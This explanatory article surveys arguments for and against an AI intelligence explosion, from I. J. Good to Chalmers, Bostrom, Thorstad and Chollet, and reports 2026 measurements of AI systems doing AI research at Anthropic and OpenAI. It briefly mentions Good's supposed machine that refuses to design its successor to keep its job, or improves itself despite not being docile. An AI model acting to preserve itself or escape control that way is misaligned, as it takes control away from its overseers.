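# Whether AI could outpace humans by improving itself, and why critics call that far-fetched

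## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, those systems build even better ones, and progress speeds up until AI far exceeds human ability. This mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, and researchers disagree about whether one is possible. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument that one could happen in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), and most later versions start from his.

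### Good's argument

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.

His conclusion depends on a repetition that he did not spell out. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes a process in which a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, each better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research.

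By definition, an ultraintelligent machine beats every human at every intellectual task, including machine design, so the hard part is building the first one. Good addressed this difficulty in a reply to the British scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good argued, without offering a calculation, that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary intelligence, doubling the cost would probably buy an ultraintelligent one.

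Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. If the machine was not docile, humans might not benefit, but the explosion could still happen because the machine could still design a better one. Good also did not think that a reluctant machine would block the process. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

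Good had made the argument before 1965. His own references trace it to a book review he wrote in 1951, and he gave a fuller account in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In the published version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined people using a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design an even better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer have to work. In his view, the result could be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

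The lecture also contains an early argument that the transition could be fast. Good thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to some critical size. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers partly because it would slow that transition and give people time to adapt.

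Three years later, Good (1962) described a more concrete route in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, one could probably build the equivalent of a human baby for many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People could educate that machine, teach it how it was constructed, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The essay used "explosive" in a fairly modest sense, to mean scientific development far faster than ever before.

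In the same essay, Good conceded that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up. He thought there was probably no such ceiling. An editor's note under the essay raised a separate doubt, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. People still raise both doubts, and the dates Good predicted have all passed.

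### How the idea reached the present

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, brought the idea to a wider public under the name "singularity". Vinge (1993) used the word for the point beyond which existing models of the future stop working, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He acknowledged that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word earlier, but apparently about technological progress in general, while Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

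Vinge's main addition to Good's argument was a claim about pace. He argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, that progress should include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. He supported this with an analogy. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, whereas humans can run "what if" scenarios in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such scenarios faster still, he argued, would bring a comparable jump. The analogy supports the idea that progress would speed up but gives no estimate of how fast it would become. Vinge also described how the prediction might fail. Hardware progress could level off in the early 2000s because people cannot automate the increasingly complex work of designing it, and the runaway would never start.

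The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is more recent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that its origin is unclear, but that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, popularised it in the 2000s and plausibly coined it. Yudkowsky used it when discussing "seed AI", an AI built to improve its own intelligence. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he reserved the term for changes that increase a system's ability to improve, not those that only make it better at its tasks. A chess program that learns to play better chess does not qualify, because playing chess well does not help it write chess programs.

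The discussion page *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Yudkowsky's post of 1 December 2008. According to the summary, when a process that is good at developing other processes is applied to itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM" (take off abruptly), and anything resembling human-scale progress is very unlikely.

Current usage is looser, which causes confusion. Ord applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it, and he includes cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic define it more narrowly, as a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. The process can therefore be well under way by the broad definition and not yet begun by the narrow one. The broad definition works as long as writers say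 each time whether humans still take part.

The word "self" is also misleading, because it suggests one program editing its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this is only one possible arrangement. The loop can run through a whole research organisation of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, as long as each round's improvements add to the capacity for the next.

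### How developers improve an AI model today

Good could only guess at what designing a better machine would involve, but companies now do it routinely. A current AI model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers by training, in which a computer runs the network on a huge set of examples and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. A better model can come from better algorithms, more computing power (often called "compute") or better data, and developers experiment to find out what works.

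Algorithms here means the design of the network and the procedure for training it. A better algorithm reaches the same capability with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving roughly every nine months. Finding such improvements is the kind of intellectual work Good had in mind, and it is the most obvious job for an AI that does research. Ord cites two small precedents. In a 2016 project, AI found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and in one from 2022 it designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which neural networks do constantly.

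Training compute is the computing power used to produce the model itself. An AI system could help design chips or plan the data centres that house them, though it cannot produce chips just by writing code. It could also pay for them indirectly. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, more capable AI raises economic output, which finances further investment in compute and data.

Data includes the text, images and code a model learns from, human ratings of its answers, and exercises with checkable solutions. AI systems could write the exercises, filter out poor material and grade the answers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats improvement through data as a separate mechanism, and adds another in which many AI systems divide the work and specialise.

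Researchers usually cannot deduce in advance which idea will help, so they run experiments, training trial models and comparing the results. The computers for these experiments are a separate expense from those that train the final model. An AI system could write the experimental code, launch the runs and analyse the results. It could also choose which experiments are worth funding, which requires what researchers call taste. AI systems doing this work would need computing power just to run, as human researchers need salaries.

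Cunningham and colleagues connect these pieces in what they call the core feedback loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and those models then find better algorithms. Compute, data and human labour also feed into the loop, and a shortage of any could weaken it.

Tracking the loop requires a measure of capability, and the two most common are both imperfect. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score. It can track progress over years, even as individual tests become too easy, but a single score can hide that a model is strong in one field and weak in another. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon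 of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

### Four claims that people run together

A good deal of the argument about intelligence explosions consists of people defending one claim while their opponents attack another.

The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this kind of feedback is nearly universal among technologies and that AI has shown it for a long time. Computers, for example, have long helped engineers design the next computers. A growing AI share of the research work doesn't establish a stronger claim. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component need not improve a system's general research ability, so a laboratory could hand over more and more tasks to AI without starting a sustained process of self-improvement.

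A stronger claim is that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues call research "automatable" once AI can match or exceed the improvements human researchers make at the same cost. Laboratories might still employ human researchers for some time after that, because of regulation or because organisations are slow to change.

The third claim is that progress accelerates without outside inputs. If a laboratory's human staff and stock of chips both stop growing, but its algorithmic efficiency still doubles in twelve months, again in nine, and again in six, the acceleration is self-sustaining. If the doublings instead take twelve months, then eighteen, then thirty, progress is slowing, which can happen even when AI does all the research.

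Self-sustaining acceleration could in principle also begin while people still work in the laboratory, since it requires human labour to stop growing but not to disappear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar view using a mathematical model, in which the process becomes self-amplifying when the feedback crosses a threshold of strength, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

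The last claim is that AI far surpasses humans, which is what Good predicted. Acceleration alone does not guarantee this. Progress might speed up for a while and then hit a limit, or AI might become very good at making AI more efficient but stay mediocre at much else. Ord adds that many recent economic models describe growth in efficiency, which yields more AI labour from the same chips. He calls this an efficiency explosion and thinks no one has yet modelled an explosion in intelligence itself. AI could also far surpass humans without self-sustaining acceleration, if people kept adding researchers and chips for long enough.

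The phrase "intelligence explosion" has no settled meaning. The survey paper *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines it as AI developing ever more advanced AI, faster and better each time, so that capabilities grow exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. These definitions are very different. Exponential growth means a constant doubling time, and algorithmic efficiency has grown roughly exponentially for years, with humans doing most of the work. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capabilities to become infinite; a model with that result must have left out some limit that would take over first. Good's wording, in which human intelligence is left far behind, describes something between the two and is closer to what most people are worried about.

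None of the four claims requires a machine to be conscious. Vinge wrote of computers that "wake up", but his reasoning about pace requires only that they solve problems quickly. Good considered the objection that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated, and added that machines might have feelings after all. *From AGI to ASI* specifies that the "self" in self-improvement is purely structural and has no further philosophical meaning. The claims don't require malice either, since a laboratory could set off every step on purpose, with systems that do exactly what their developers ask.

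For any of these claims, whether it will come true, when, and how fast are largely separate questions. Someone may think an intelligence explosion is certain but a century away, or doubt that it will ever happen but believe that, if it did, it would start soon. The question of speed is about takeoff, the researchers' term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts months or less, a slow one years or decades, and either could begin next year or in 2100. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was talking mostly about timing when he compared worrying about such risks to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and a person who accepted his timing could still expect a takeoff of a few weeks.

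## Does an explosion follow from machines that can design better machines?

Even if each machine can design a better one, Good never established how much better the next machine will be or how long it will take to build. If each improvement is smaller than the last, the machines can keep improving forever without ever becoming much better than the first. Most of the serious dispute about Good's argument is over the size and speed of these improvements.

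### Chalmers's version of the argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated Good's argument as a set of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are:

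- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so this claim is much more cautious than a prediction of takeoff in days. Each premise also holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban.

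Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain appears to be a machine, and people should eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster. For the extension premise, he argues that people will probably reach AI by a method they can easily improve. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce smarter children. Brain emulation has a similar limit, because a more faithful emulation is no smarter than the original brain. Machine learning is easier to improve, because developers can refine the learning algorithm or extend the training. Developers now build their leading systems this way, so the premise looks stronger than it did in 2010.

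The amplification premise draws on Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creators by some ratio. It builds a successor that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, the successor does likewise, and after enough generations the result is AI++. This works only if every increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption.

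Even if every machine designs a better one, the total gain depends on the size of each improvement. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, even an infinite number of generations adds only about 21% in total. Chalmers raises this possibility when he considers how the thesis might fail.

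Chalmers defends the thesis briefly. He thinks a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that make the next generation more than 10% more intelligent. He also points out that a relatively small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing design a computer, where an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that it confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still could not have designed a computer.

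Thorstad is right on both counts, but Chalmers doesn't need the thesis to hold always, only for one type of system over enough generations to get far beyond humans. That is still dozens of generations in the example above, and Turing's case is evidence for one at most. Chalmers himself calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. His argument is valid, but it depends on how much returns diminish over those generations, which hasn't been measured.

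### If intelligence is not a single scale

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) reject a more basic assumption, that there is a single scale of intelligence. Without one, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no definite meaning, and neither does a series of ever more intelligent machines. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a related complaint after hearing Chalmers give a talk on the subject. He wrote on the website of the IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, that Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. Chalmers's paper does define them, but by comparing levels of intelligence, so the definitions don't help against someone who denies that there are such levels.

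Chalmers's paper also gives a version of the argument that replaces intelligence with two specific abilities, G and H. Systems with more G are proportionately better at creating systems with still more G. Programming ability might be an example. H is an ability that people care about for other reasons, such as scientific reasoning, and it rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a system with more G than they have, then, absent defeaters, G explodes and H explodes with it.

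The objection therefore doesn't refute the explosion, but it changes what a believer has to show. The word "intelligence" covers both programming and science, so someone who uses it can assume a link between them without arguing for it. In the revised argument, that link is a separate claim that could be false. Chalmers accepts this and warns that abilities which go together in humans need not go together in machines.

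He also points out that the link can be indirect. A system with a lot of G need not be good at H itself if it can build another system that is. An AI that was excellent at designing training methods but poor at chemistry might still train another AI to do chemistry well. Its success would depend partly on having the data and a way to check the answers, which differ from field to field. AI could plausibly get far ahead of people in some kinds of work and not in others.

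### Effort divided by resistance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the uncertainty about pace as a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

The left side is the rate at which a system's intelligence, I, increases. O, which Bostrom calls optimization power, is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. R, which he calls recalcitrance, is the system's resistance to improvement. The formula is true more or less by definition, so it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies how O and R change as the system improves.

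At first, O comes from human researchers. Bostrom expects a "crossover", after which most of the effort comes from the system itself, so that O rises with I. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) works out two of the cases that can follow. When O rises with I, intelligence grows exponentially if R stays constant, but only linearly if R also rises in step with I. The same calculation covers other cases, and O is assumed to be proportional to I in every row of the table.

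| Resistance as intelligence rises | Growth of intelligence | Time for each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion to intelligence | Hyperbolic (infinite at a finite date) | Half as long |
| Stays constant | Exponential | The same |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | Linear | Twice as long |
| Rises with the square of intelligence | Slower than linear | Four times as long |

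Only the top row gives self-sustaining acceleration, and in the bottom two rows progress slows down.

Bostrom argued for the top row partly from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If computer systems double in capability every 18 months while the effort behind them stays roughly constant, resistance must be falling in inverse proportion to capability. If an AI then adds effort of its own that grows with its intelligence, the result is hyperbolic growth. In Bostrom's example, according to Thorstad, intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

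Thorstad disputes both halves of the supposition. He argues that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, citing economists who estimate that each doubling took eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Transistor counts are also a poor measure of intelligence. They rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. These objections remove Bostrom's evidence for the top row, but they don't establish which row is correct, because designing chips and improving AI algorithms are different kinds of research.

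Bostrom also gave more specific reasons to expect low resistance. For example, a system that had just reached human level could read the whole internet, or its owners could buy it far more hardware. Commenters in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, doubted that such easy gains would still be available by then, since a developer would probably have used them to reach human level. They seem to have been right about the reading, since current models learn from enormous amounts of internet text early in their training. Bostrom also suggested that a single missing insight might make the rest of the system work. That could happen, but as Thorstad says, Bostrom gave no evidence that it was likely.

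Benthall tried to show from first principles that resistance to self-improvement must be high, at least for prediction, which he considers part of any intelligent activity. He says a system can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy has a maximum, and hardware limits speed. He argues that a system has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions without learning from data, and that both data and hardware have to come from outside.

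Benthall makes a good argument against the idea that a program could become superintelligent just by editing its own code, without new chips or data. The argument is much weaker when applied to an AI laboratory, which buys chips and collects data all the time. It also shows that limits exist, but not how far away they are. Benthall himself says it is not decisive.

### The return on each round

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the problem as one of investment. An AI uses some of its thinking to get better hardware or algorithms, which let it do more thinking. Yudkowsky calls this gain the return on cognitive reinvestment and asks whether each unit invested yields more than one unit in return.

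He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor that people built, but warns that he doesn't mean the comparison as an argument. In a reactor, k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. In Chicago on 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team brought k to 1.0006. The neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

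It grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If k had reached 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the pace depends on both the length of each round and the return from it. Rounds are short for an AI that can improve by rewriting its software and very long for one that has to wait for a new chip factory. Bostrom's formula combines length and return in a single term, resistance, but considering them separately is helpful.

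Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. When k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". In his example, improvement grows only as the logarithm of the work put in, so with base-10 logarithms, a million units of work produce six units of improvement. Reinvesting those six brings the total to 1,000,006 units of work, which produce 6.000003 units of improvement. When k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. When k is well above 1 and the rounds are short, the result is an explosion. Yudkowsky favours the explosion and argues against the middle case.

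Yudkowsky's evidence for a high return comes from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution did not need exponentially more effort for each further gain in brainpower. He calls this summary incredibly oversimplified. Even a careful version would only describe the returns to natural selection, and engineers might find the same steps easier or harder. His other argument is more persuasive. Agriculture, science and computers brought enormous gains, but people could never use them to get bigger brains or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so human history may understate what is possible. Nobody can work out the size of the difference from this argument alone, and he presents the size of the return as an open problem.

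### Why growth might fade

Thorstad makes the most thorough case that the returns will be too low. He grants the concept of general intelligence and the possibility that machines will approach the human level, but disputes that growth will then keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

Thorstad first argues that growth of this kind is rare, so anyone who predicts it needs very good evidence, and a current trend isn't enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted it would become infinite in 2026. But the United Nations projection he cites has it levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ordinary exponential growth may also be too slow to count as an explosion, since at 2% a year a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years.

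He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as the easier ones are used up, and he argues that replacing the researchers with machines won't help much because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole process. If nine-tenths of a calculation becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the calculation runs only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the laws of physics also limit progress.

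Thorstad's last reason is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest gains in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that performance grew at best linearly while computing power grew exponentially.

Whether mach improvement counts as an explosion depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings, for example, are built so that a lead of 400 points means odds of roughly ten to one at any level of play. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, but its odds against any given older version multiply by roughly ten with each gain. It isn't obvious which of these measures its intelligence. Chalmers noted that an explosion on one scale can disappear on a logarithmic one. Thorstad can fairly ask people who expect an explosion which scale they mean, but linear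 growth on one scale doesn't rule out an explosion either.

Thorstad's case shows that an explosion is not the default expectation, but he doesn't claim it is physically impossible. Some of his objections are also weaker against a more modest claim. He accepts that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. A process that runs ten times faster before it hits a bottleneck would still fit a decade of progress into a year. He also notes that many models of explosive growth already include diminishing returns, so the disagreement is over how steep they are.

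### Brains, surroundings and the record of science

François Chollet, who created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, thinks the mistake goes deeper. In an essay of November 2017, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, he argued that the idea misunderstands both intelligence and self-improving systems. Yudkowsky answered him nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which grew out of an institute Yudkowsky founded.)

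Chollet first claims that intelligence depends on its surroundings. Octopuses and humans are each good at living their own kind of life, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He supports the claim with the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. On this view, improving a mind alone can't make it arbitrarily intelligent, because its body, environment and culture would have to develop too.

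Yudkowsky replies that the theorem averages over every conceivable world, including worlds without patterns. In our world, where the past is some guide to the future, some methods work on a much wider range of problems than others. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them to go there. He accepts that any mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but the amount needed could be three days or three decades.

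Chollet also points out that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky thinks this shows little, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Even the smartest chimpanzee can't build a rocket, but it would have been wrong to infer from this that humans couldn't. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger on these points. Dependence on surroundings could slow an AI down, but it doesn't limit the AI to just above the human level.

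Yudkowsky's favourite example is weaker evidence than he wants it to be. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, learned without any human games and far surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky asks why an AI couldn't do the same with scientific reasoning. One answer is that Go has exact rules, and a computer can play and score a game with very little computation. Some AI research is similar, such as making code run faster, but other research requires a long and expensive training run to find out whether an idea works.

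Chollet's second claim, that self-improving systems are all around us and don't explode, is harder to answer. Manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, he says, and empires use their armies to acquire bigger armies. Science may be the closest thing to a self-improving AI, since its results include better scientific tools, yet he argues that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, an interview clip from the AI Podcast, he accepts that people can speed up any problem-solving process, but says that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck.

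In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has advanced at a steady pace. He blames human bureaucracies, which he wouldn't expect inside a single AI, but offers little evidence for this explanation. He also cites the world economy, which feeds its output back into production and has grown exponentially despite bottlenecks. That is a fair answer to Chollet's statement that such systems "cannot achieve exponential progress in practice". But in Yudkowsky's own 2013 paper, steady exponential growth is the middle case, with k only a little above 1, so the economy's growth isn't evidence for an explosion.

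The history of science doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because scientists have never been able to upgrade their own brains. But it does show that a field can keep improving itself for a long time while making only steady progress. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain which bottleneck it removes and how much of the total delay that bottleneck causes.

### Faster thinking and better thinking

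The AI researcher Toby Walsh objects that thinking faster is not the same as thinking better. Some versions of the argument, including Vinge's, do rely heavily on speed. A passage that Chalmers quotes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky relies on it almost entirely. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of work. Once AIs do the work and run on the computers they design, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings are finished after four years.

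If that series ran its course, it would produce a machine that thinks extremely fast but can only have thoughts the first machine could have had. If the first machine couldn't come up with a better learning algorithm in any amount of time, a faster version couldn't either. Walsh's objection therefore succeeds against an explosion that consists only of speed. It doesn't apply to Good's argument, which is about better designs, and Chalmers explicitly refuses to count extra speed as extra intelligence.

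Speed still matters if each round already brings some improvement, because it shortens the rounds. Chalmers suggests that even with diminishing returns, a limited gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would have some of the effects of an explosion. The size of those effects depends on how much of the work is thinking. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer mentioned in *Superintelligence 6*, believes that faster thought would help very little because slower processes would soon limit progress.

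In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky says he would expect progress to speed up by perhaps 50 times if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but could not run new physics or biology experiments. If they kept their normal brains and got processors a thousand times faster, he would expect a factor of 5 at most. These are rough guesses, but people can study the underlying question of how much of the delay in AI research comes from thinking and how much from waiting for computers.

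### One system or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the improvement would happen in one place, and questions whether a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. He and Yudkowsky began arguing about this in late 2008 and debated it live in 2011, and a collection of their writing documents the exchange. According to Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's position, which he says Hanson has not confirmed, any one AI would be a tiny part of an economy of more than seven billion people, and its progress would come mostly from everyone else's chips, tools and discoveries. Vinding (2020), in *When Machines Improve Machines*, goes further and concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

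Chollet made a similar point about civilisation. Yudkowsky replied by citing a chess match in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum. He argues that large groups of humans combine their thinking badly, so one good mind can beat a great many ordinary ones. This works for chess, where Kasparov needed nothing from his opponents, but an AI project needs chips, electricity and money from the economy it is supposed to outpace.

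By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson himself predicted in 1998 that an economy with machine workers would double in size every one to twelve months, compared with about every 23 years at 3% annual growth. His objection is therefore mainly to a sudden explosion inside one system, and it is compatible with a very rapid one spread across many companies and countries. In the second case, people would have more time to react, and no single project would be likely to end up in control of everything.

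Which of these pictures is right depends on how much of its own improvement a project can supply. *Superintelligence 6* illustrates this with Google. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5% of their working time searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, an effect far too small to notice. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10% improvement in the products would make the company almost 10% more productive. An AI system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results might come close to that, though search engines never did.

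## How much AI research can AI systems do today?

By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the companies that build them, and they could run many experiments with little help. People still chose the research questions, and they often had to correct an AI system partway through a long task. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which each measured their own systems using their own methods.

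Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the experiment, building the code and datasets, running the training, analysing the results and communicating them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, uses this scheme to sort the output of the company's coding agents, AI systems that can write and run programs on their own. OpenAI measured the output in tokens, the word fragments a model produces. Every category grew between January and August. In January the largest was code for research and infrastructure. By August the agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output.

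Token counts understate the amount of planning, since a decision may take one sentence and the resulting program thousands of lines. But OpenAI also says outright that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

### Choosing what to try next

The most direct test of AI research judgment is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which tested whether Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, could pick a better next step than a human researcher. Anthropic used real working sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were using Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before eventually getting back on track.

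Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic also ran the test on 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong. The models won only about 20% of the time, which suggests that the judge didn't simply prefer whatever Claude wrote.

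The improvement between models is more informative than either score because both models faced the same moments. But the difference is only about 17 of 129 moments, so its exact size is uncertain. The test also covers only the next move in an investigation that a person had already chosen to start.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work in which AI systems predicted which research ideas would succeed, in some situations more accurately than human experts. A laboratory could use that ability to decide which experiments to pay for. But ranking other people's ideas is a different skill from thinking of a good one, and Anthropic still considers people better at choosing problems and recognizing when an approach is a dead end.

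### Writing the code and running it

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative, partly because its system for tracing who wrote each line has gaps.

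The share of lines of code that Claude writes at Anthropic is a poor guide to its share of the work, because a line can be trivial and an engineer still directs and reviews what Claude writes. Line counts also don't measure quality. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagree.

Anthropic also measured how often Claude completed a coding session without correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option that was causing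 the crashes, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. A Claude model judged whether these sessions succeeded too, and the rate can shift in the short term when engineers change what they use Claude for.

Some of this is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed.

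Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it repeats a test in which Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

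The 52-fold figure is a poor guide to how much faster Anthropic could train a real model. As Anthropic points out, the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and experts have already worked a lot on a laboratory's main training code. The human figure also covers only one working day, and the same person may be able to do much better in a month. But every model started from the same code, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows a large improvement at this type of task. This type suits AI best because a computer can check and time each version automatically, which lets Claude try a great many and keep the fastest.

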